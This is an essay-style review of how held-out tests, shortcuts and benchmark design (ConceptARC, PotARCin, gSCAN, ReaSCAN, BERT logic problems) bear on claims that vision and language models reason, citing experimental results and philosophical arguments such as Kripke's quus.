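On the boards, the newest models in the table did about as well with pictures as with text, whereas on ConceptARC, o3 without Python scored more than 70 points lower with pictures. The newest models may no longer have serious trouble reading a simple grid from a picture, but the boards don't require them to discover a rule from examples.

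Pictures still cause difficulty when models have to learn from examples. *TwinICL* (September 2026) gave six models 16 worked examples as either text or images, and all six scored 12 to 29 points lower with images. *ARCANA* (October 2026) also found that adding images lowered most models' scores on its analogy puzzles.

Writing code helps models solve these puzzles, as it helped o3. In *Solve Vision with Code* (November 2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code had perfect scores on puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of figures. Gemini CLI scored 0.935 out of 1.

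The perfect scores on patterns in new objects also need careful interpretation, because Minegishi and colleagues offered only two choices and note that the test was too easy to rank the best models. When the pattern was an equal number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose it 82.5% of the time. Smaller models often chose the familiar objects instead. GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern 32% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when asked to think step by step.

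### Ten test inputs for every rule

An unintended rule can give the right answer on a single test grid by luck. Claude's rule about the stacked shapes would have worked on all three of the task's test grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a larger collection with ten test inputs per task.

ConceptARC-100 has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts, 1,600 in total. A generator builds each task from a layout that arranges the objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes them. For example, "recolour everything inside the rectangle" and "recolour everything above the line" have the same action but different selectors. Every task is a program, so it can produce as many examples as needed. The researchers checked all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% whose rule was inconsistent or unclear from the three examples.

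More test inputs make it harder to succeed with a rule that only sometimes works. If a solver has probability q of getting each input right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n right is qⁿ.

| Share of inputs answered correctly | One input right | All three right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
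| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A rule that works half the time, like o3's rule for placing the line, would pass a one-input test half the time but a ten-input test only about once in a thousand. But the table also shows that even with the right rule, a solver that makes a mistake on one grid in twenty fails the ten-input test 40% of the time. And if the generator always links the shortcut to the correct answer, even ten inputs won't reveal the shortcut.

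Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and presented the grids as text. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the inputs correctly. It got all ten inputs right on 23.2% of the tasks and at least one right on 93.2%. For comparison, the first two rows of the next table are calculated from the same 63.5% average.

| Solver | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
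| Either masters a task completely or fails it completely | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Has the same chance of success on every input | almost 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

The model lies between these two extremes. It mastered some tasks, but on 70% of the tasks it got some inputs right and others wrong. Faulty tasks can't explain most of these mixed results, because at least one of the models solved all ten inputs on 68.9% of the tasks.

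Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to apply the inferred rule consistently. But the models answered each test input in a separate run, so they had to infer the rule from the three examples each time. The repeated runs by Beger and colleagues show how often a model's rule can change between attempts. Asking a model to state a rule once and then apply it to ten inputs would distinguish between inferring different rules and misapplying the same one.

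Accuracy also depended on the concept. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3% on "center" but 40.3% on "order", 36.3% on "same and different" and 33.3% on "count". The low scores are on tasks that require comparing or counting objects instead of locating them.

On the original ConceptARC, the same model had scored 86.7%. Mondorf and colleagues consider the new tasks no harder, and suspect that recent models saw the old ones in training, because those tasks have been public since 2023. The suspicion is reasonable, but the tasks also differ. On "count", where the score fell from 91.1% to 33.3%, the original tasks usually show the result as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as stripes across the input grid.

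The researchers also trained VARC, a small vision network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), from scratch on the three examples of each task. It answered 17.6% of the test inputs correctly and got all ten right on only 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples per task, these figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%, higher than those of any language model, though the language models had only three examples. Three examples fit many rules, and the additional ones evidently ruled out many of the partial rules that VARC would otherwise have learned.

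### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than transform one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tested five other uses of the rules in ARC's 400 public training tasks. The model had to write the rule as a Python program, sort pairs of grids into valid and invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. A computer can check a rule written as a program, so nobody has to judge its wording.

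Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Kimi K2.5 when the tasks were scored in the usual way, solving 87.6% of them to Kimi's 63.4%. But Claude passed all five of the other tests on only 37.6% of the tasks, slightly below Kimi's 38.6%.

Part of the drop occurs because the probabilities of passing independent tests multiply. But the models passed all five tests more often than this predicts, because tasks that were easy in one form tended to be easy in the others.

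Beger, Yi and Mitchell report that models' answers often contradicted rules the models had written down correctly. On tasks where the model had written a correct program, only 21.1% of its wrong answers agreed with that program. But a correct program will normally disagree with a wrong answer, so most of this disagreement follows from the definitions. Every test also began in a new conversation, so the model didn't have its program in context when it answered the other questions. It may have inferred a different rule each time, as with the ten inputs.

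One experiment used 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Testing five different uses of a rule once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing the same use five times did so in 20.2%. Changing the use added only about five percentage points, so most of the failures would have appeared from repetition alone. On these tasks at least, the model's main weakness was unreliability, and it had only a little additional trouble applying a rule to a new use.

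All five models did much worse on 50 new tasks that the team wrote by hand, passing all five tests on 1% to 8% of them. The new tasks were probably harder, but developers had also reportedly trained some of these models on the public ARC tasks.

### How models group the puzzles internally

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the internal vector that a model formed after reading a task's three examples, and averaged it over eight different sets of examples. They then measured the probability that two tasks with the same label have more similar vectors than two tasks with different labels. A probability of 50% means that the label makes no difference.

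| Label shared by the tasks | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring or moving | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector, the way of picking out objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B mainly grouped tasks by layout in its early layers. In later layers, it grouped them by the operation they required, even when the tasks belonged to different concepts. For example, in those layers a task about recolouring objects inside a frame was closer to one about recolouring objects above a line than to one about removing objects inside a frame.

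Tasks with the same action might just look alike, so the researchers restricted the comparison to tasks with the same layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. A similar comparison using visual features alone, without the model, gave 60%.

Models could group tasks by operation and still understand the rules, since every rule includes an operation and people might sort the tasks the same way. The low figure for selectors is more suggestive of poor understanding, because a concept like "inside and outside" depends mainly on choosing the right objects. Models may represent the operation more clearly than which objects it applies to, but the vectors could also encode the selector without it having much effect on their overall similarity.

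Mondorf and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, so a model might not use this grouping when it solves a task. Minegishi and colleagues intervened in open models, using ARC tasks shown as images. They first used their own test to identify attention heads (small components that move information between parts of the input) that favoured the pattern over the familiar objects. Switching off these heads reduced performance on ARC more than switching off randomly chosen ones.

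## What a held-out test can show about reasoning

Few experiments examine the rules that models state or the vectors inside them. Most report accuracy on held-out items, and any conclusion about reasoning rests on an argument that usually goes unstated. When accuracy is high, the argument has four steps:

1. The model had never seen the test items.
2. Only the intended rule gives the right answers to them.
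3. So the model has learned the rule.
4. So the model can reason in general.

Arguments from high accuracy and from low accuracy can both fail at any step. When accuracy is low, people argue that a model with the rule would have passed, so this one lacks the rule and must have memorised its training data.

### How new the test items are

For most pretrained VLMs, nobody can check whether the test items were new, because the web training data may contain them. An experimenter who trains a model from scratch can check, but items can still be new to different degrees. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) sort tests by a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner has weak systematicity if it understands "Mary loves John" after seeing each name in the same position, as in "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John". It has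 quasi-systematicity if it can also do this inside nested clauses, and strong systematicity if it understands a word in a position the word never occupied in training, for example as the object of a sentence after appearing only as the subject.

Vegner and colleagues classify both CLEVR and the Concept Binding Benchmark for CLIP as tests of weak systematicity. They also put datasets that recombine properties such as colour and shape in this category, because colour in those datasets always fills a shape and never its outline. A model that passes can recognise a blue cube, but it may not recognise a cube drawn with a blue outline.

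Random splits require even less reasoning. When Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of SCAN's commands from training, the test commands without a conjunction still appeared there eight times on average, presumably as parts of longer commands.

### Commands in a grid world

It is harder than it looks to establish that only the intended rule gives the right answers. gSCAN is a good example. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) built it by adding a small world to SCAN. An agent stands in a grid of coloured shapes, usually 6×6 cells, and receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The model must produce the sequence of turns and steps that carries out the command. In SCAN, a command always has the same answer, but in gSCAN the answer depends on where the objects are. The model receives the properties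 of each cell as a list of numbers, so the task involves no real vision.

Several held-out tests share one training set of about 360,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct. The first model is the recurrent network of Ruis and colleagues, and the second is a general-purpose transformer from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021).

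| Held out of training | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 99.3 |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 22.2 |

The transformer nearly solved the first three tests. But *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021) found that gSCAN requires little use of sentence structure. A reader can still work out what "walk to the red square cautiously" means when its words are shuffled. In the "yellow square" test, a model needed both words to find the target in only 62.7% of the examples. The colour alone was enough in 25.2%, the shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%.

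A model that used only one word at a time could therefore find the target for certain in at most 37% of the examples. The transformer found it in 99.9%, so it must have combined colour with shape. However, a very simple mechanism can combine them. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head to find objects from two-word commands. It got every held-out combination right, and they worked out how. Each cell's score rises with every word its object matches. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder matches two words, a blue cylinder or a red circle matches one, and a green square matches none.

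Counting matches is a correct rule for commands of this kind, and it works for any new pair. But it doesn't use word order, so a model that relied on it would confuse "the red circle in the same row as the blue square" with "the blue circle in the same row as the red square".

ReaSCAN adds relative clauses like these. It also adds distractors, which are objects that a model will choose if it ignores part of the command. The command "walk to the red circle that is in the same row as the blue square" could have these distractors:

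| Distractor | Misleads a model that ignores |
|---|---|
| A red cylinder in the same row as the blue square | Shape |
| A blue circle in the same row as a red square | Word order |
| A red circle in a different row | The relation |

On commands with two relative clauses, the recurrent network scored 89.8% when the distractors were random objects and 52.8% when they were chosen to mislead. A network that represents the objects as a graph scored 98.0% and 96.9%. The two networks looked fairly similar with random distractors, but the harder test showed that only the graph network was reliably using the whole command.

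Even the graph network did worse on some held-out combinations. With red squares as targets, it scored 80.3% on gSCAN and 42.1% on ReaSCAN, although ReaSCAN's longer commands may explain part of the drop. A later transformer by Sikarwar and colleagues reached 93.1% on ReaSCAN. That is much better evidence that a model learned the intended rule than the same score on gSCAN would be, because Wu and colleagues had removed several other ways to reach that score from ReaSCAN.

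The training set also affects whether a test item can reveal a shortcut. In the comparison by Dasgupta and colleagues, a correct answer about the blue cube is evidence that the model learned a rule only if training included red cubes as well as spheres.

Psychologists have had this problem when testing animals. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a pair that differs, which seems to require the concept of sameness. Vegner and colleagues recount that later experiments found some animals succeeded by responding to how varied each set of items was.

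### Logic problems with built-in cues

Better distractors can remove shortcuts that come from careless design, but some shortcuts follow from the task itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied these in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using short logic problems in plain English. A problem might be whether Alice is calm, given that she is kind and tall, that anyone kind and tall is brave, and that anyone brave is calm. She is, and showing it takes two steps. The problems need up to six steps and contain up to 120 rules.

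They used BERT, a language model from 2018. They first set its weights by hand to prove that a network of this design can solve every problem in the set. They then trained BERT in the normal way on examples from one of two generators. The "rules first" generator draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "answers first" generator decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible problem, but with different probabilities. The table shows percentage accuracy.

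| Training | Test | One step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had fully learned them would do equally well on both. Training on a mixture of the two did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on those from a slightly changed "answers first" generator.

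Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical cues, such as the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules more often have the answer "true". In the "rules first" set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This cue follows from logic, so any natural way of generating the problems will produce it. CLEVR-POC's questions about hidden objects must contain a similar cue. Adding a constraint can only rule values out, so questions with more constraints tend to have fewer correct values.

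To test whether BERT used this cue, the researchers made a training set of the same size in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. Training on this set raised BERT's accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The cue therefore caused only part of the failure.

Removing several cues at once is expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and p is more than half, balancing them requires generating

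1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, p was 90.8%, which means about 5.5 times as many. For those that also had a particular average rule length, p was 97.5%, and the factor was 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raised p to 99.1% and the factor to 56. There are also cues that nobody has thought of.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason. The results for the model trained on "rules first" problems support a weaker conclusion, since its accuracy on the "answers first" set stayed above 90% for problems of up to four steps. It may have learned to follow short chains and relied on cues for longer ones. The results for the model trained on "answers first" problems fit their conclusion better, because it failed a third of the time on problems that needed one step. Both models had to answer without writing out any steps, whereas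 current models can write them out.

### Plus and quus

Even if a test had none of these cues, it would contain only finitely many items, and more than one rule would fit them all. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

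x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

The person answers 125 to "68 plus 57", but nothing in their past sums favours 125 over 5.

The same is true of any training set and test combined. CLEVR has 24 colour-shape pairs. If training and test cover 20 of them and the task is a yes/no question about the pair, then 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit all the observed answers and differ only on the other four pairs. If scenes can be of any size, the number of such rules is infinite.

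Kripke's argument was about people, who have also done only finitely many sums, so it can't by itself show that models differ from people. Barman and colleagues reply that other speakers keep correcting a person's usage, while a model at test time faces only a fixed record of judgements. But they accept that this correction determines which answers are right and doesn't explain what ability produces them.

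The practical problem with a trained network is also narrower than Kripke's. Ordinary training data doesn't favour quus over addition, whereas in BERT's logic problems, counting the rules did help predict the answers. A test can be useful without excluding every conceivable rule, as long as it excludes those that the data or the network's design makes likely.

A large random test excludes rules that are often wrong on items of the same kind as those in the test. A rule that is wrong once in a hundred items would get all 300 items in a test right only about 5% of the time. But this calculation doesn't cover items that the generator rarely or never produces, which is how BERT could do so well on one set of logic problems and so badly on the other.

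An adversarial test needs far fewer items, because the experimenter chooses ones on which a particular shortcut fails. The answer 125 to "68 plus 57" excludes quus, though not a version that differs from addition only from 1,000 upward. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to give directions from records of taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but when the experimenters forced it to make a detour, far fewer of its routes were valid. It had learned road connections that don't exist, which ordinary journeys had not revealed.

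Checking the steps as well as the answer excludes still more possible rules. Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all its written states were correct in only 24 of those 90. The other 66 correct answers are not evidence that it followed the procedure. They also don't show that it can't add, because it may have used another sound method.

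### Not seeing, not knowing and not applying

A model can fail a held-out test for several reasons other than memorisation. It may have misread the scene, or it may know the rule but not apply it. Different controls can help to separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the scene | Supply a correct description of the scene | The score rises |
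| The model doesn't know the rule | Supply the rule in words | The score rises |
| The model knows the rule but doesn't apply it | Ask for the rule along with the answer | The rule is right but the answer is wrong |

A flaw in ReaSCAN shows how missing information in the input can look like a failure to reason. Some of its objects are boxes that can contain other objects. If an object was in the top left corner of a box, the dataset added the object's properties to the box's, so the input no longer showed which colour belonged to which, and no model could recover this by reasoning. When Sikarwar and colleagues gave boxes separate entries, accuracy on a held-out pair of relations, "same size as" and "inside of", rose from 72.7% to 86.0%.

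In gSCAN's tests of "cautiously" and "while spinning", by contrast, the agent usually found the object. Qiu and colleagues found that it finished in the right cell 97.9% of the time in the first test and 88.2% in the second, even though most or all of its action sequences were wrong. It had practised pulling objects and had practised spinning with other verbs, but it left out actions when it had to pull while spinning. These results rule out misreading as the main cause, but they don't show whether the model lacked the rule or failed to apply it.

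Sometimes a model can't learn the intended rule because the training data doesn't contain enough information. ReaSCAN's hardest test nests one relative clause inside another. For example, the agent may have to go to a red square "that is" in the same row as a blue cylinder "that is" in the same column as a green circle. Here the cylinder has to be in the circle's column. The training commands had "and" in place of the second "that is", so the square had to be in the circle's column instead. In training, "that is" only ever introduced a condition on the target. An English speaker would know that it can also describe another object, but a model trained from scratch had no way to learn this.

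Models scored only 20% to 30% on this test. Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" with "and" in every test command, and their model gave the same answer as before 93% of the time. It was following a consistent rule that fitted all its training data, so its failure was not a sign of memorisation. They then added commands with two nested clauses to the training set and tested the model on commands with three, where it scored 85.6%.

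Barman and colleagues found a model that knew a rule but often failed to apply it. They asked models to turn a word problem into a formula, then use that formula to solve a second problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 of 214 formulas correctly. Using those 191, it solved 181 of the new problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when they covered a much wider range. The formulas were the same, so the difference must come from applying them, probably from arithmetic errors.

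Even the format of the answers can affect how well a model scores. In COGS, a test described by Vegner and colleagues, models translate sentences into logical formulas. A revised version removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and numbered the variables differently, without changing the formulas' meaning. The same kinds of model did much better on sentences with new structures in the revised version.

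### Fair comparisons with people

Researchers often judge a model's failures by comparing it with people. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that such comparisons need the same care as those between adults and infants. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity. In three cases, a fairer test reduced an apparent difference between people and image networks.

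| Apparent difference | Fairer test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to a picture fool networks but not people | Pass the networks' input through a model of the human retina | Changes that still fool the networks also mislead people who see the picture briefly |
| Networks label visual noise as familiar objects | Make people choose from the same kind of labels | People choose the networks' label more often than chance |
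| Recognition fails abruptly below a certain crop size in people, but gradually in networks | Choose the crops to suit the networks | The networks' accuracy also drops abruptly |

A difference between people and networks is stronger evidence if it remains when the test is fair. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still scored at chance after a million. Firestone argues that unfairness in the test doesn't explain this gap, since people and networks had the same labels and even ducklings can learn similar tasks. But these were image classifiers from 2018, so the result is not evidence about current VLMs.

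Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two mistakes that lead people to underrate language models. One is to overlook auxiliary factors, such as a test requiring an extra skill, that lower a model's score but aren't part of the ability being tested. For example, language models did worse on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when the alphabet was scrambled. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without running code.

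A model that has learned a general method may also score poorly because it can't do enough computation, for example when it must answer without writing out its reasoning, or because one process inside it interferes with another. Small transformers that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, first memorise the sums in their training data and later develop a general method. For a while they contain both, and the memorised answers lower their accuracy on new sums. A low score during that period would not reliably show whether the network had a general method.

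A method can count as real ability without resembling the human one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it has to be general. An unfamiliar procedure that adds any numbers correctly is general, unlike a table of memorised sums. By this standard, a model that finds a red cylinder by counting matching words has a real ability, although it doesn't extend to sentences where word order matters.

Auxiliary factors could become an excuse for any failure. Millière and Rathkopf limit this by requiring that the factor lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Whether a factor is separate depends on the claim being tested. Misreading a colour is an auxiliary factor if the question is whether a VLM can apply a constraint, but not if the question is whether it can reason about pictures.

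Human scores need the same scrutiny. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Millière gives the example of expecting near-perfect scores from a network while dismissing people's errors as slips. People also got some CLEVR questions wrong, and nobody concluded from those errors that they can't count or compare colours.

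### From synthetic scenes to photographs

A model that passes a well-designed test on synthetic scenes by using the intended rule may still fail on photographs. In gSCAN and ReaSCAN, the input lists each object's colour, shape and size separately, whereas a photograph mixes them with lighting, background and viewpoint. Sikarwar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work. Matching "red" to an entry for red doesn't show that a transformer can recognise red in a shadow.

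Defenders of synthetic tests reply that causal claims require control over the data. Zhang and colleagues changed how the number of rules was related to the answers while keeping the size of the training set and the overall mix of rule counts the same, so they could conclude that the number of rules caused some of BERT's errors. Removing every red cube from a set of photographs would also remove the rooms, toys and captions that tend to come with red cubes, and the loss of any of these could explain a change in accuracy.

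*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how models learn words, gives another reason to use synthetic data. Its artificial sentences present the pattern as clearly as possible, so a model that fails to learn it there would be unlikely to learn it from messier text. But the paper also acknowledges that such regular sentences may lead a model to use shortcuts that it would be less likely to use with richer language. The model may therefore have truly failed to learn the pattern, even if the dataset caused the particular shortcut.

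The defenders are right about causes, but a cause found in one setting may be weaker or absent in another. Someone who wants to apply the result to photographs needs to make a similar change there. Kempf and colleagues came close to this when they trained CLIP with and without sketches of certain objects, but they had less control over everything else in the pictures.

### From one rule to reasoning

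The inference from learning one rule to reasoning in general has the least support. If the tests in this field all measured one general ability, models should rank in roughly the same order on each. But Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which the same methods ranked differently on different datasets for compositional generalisation. Rankings also changed between tests on CLEVR scenes. NS-VQA was perfect on the ordinary questions but did worse than FiLM and MAC on CLOSURE's questions with "and".

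*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers introduced benchmarks to replace broad claims about intelligence with measurements of narrow, well-defined problems. They now use benchmark scores to support broad claims again. The paper argues that a more abstract conclusion needs stronger evidence. The claim that a model names the colour of unseen cubes correctly needs little beyond the score, but the claim that it reasons compositionally also needs evidence that the test rules out the likely shortcuts, that other tests of the same ability agree, and that the result holds for other rules and other kinds of image.

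Evidence from inside a model can help, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) criticises treating equal performance as proof of the same mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about internal representations, but most of the tests it inspired measure only behaviour. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to look inside any model that passes a well-designed test. A model that passed without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because they thought systematic behaviour required such representations.

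A model can also contain the right information and still fail to generalise. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe, a transformer learned tasks that each combined several hidden variables. The researchers could read these variables from the transformer's internal vectors, yet it failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the variables directly.
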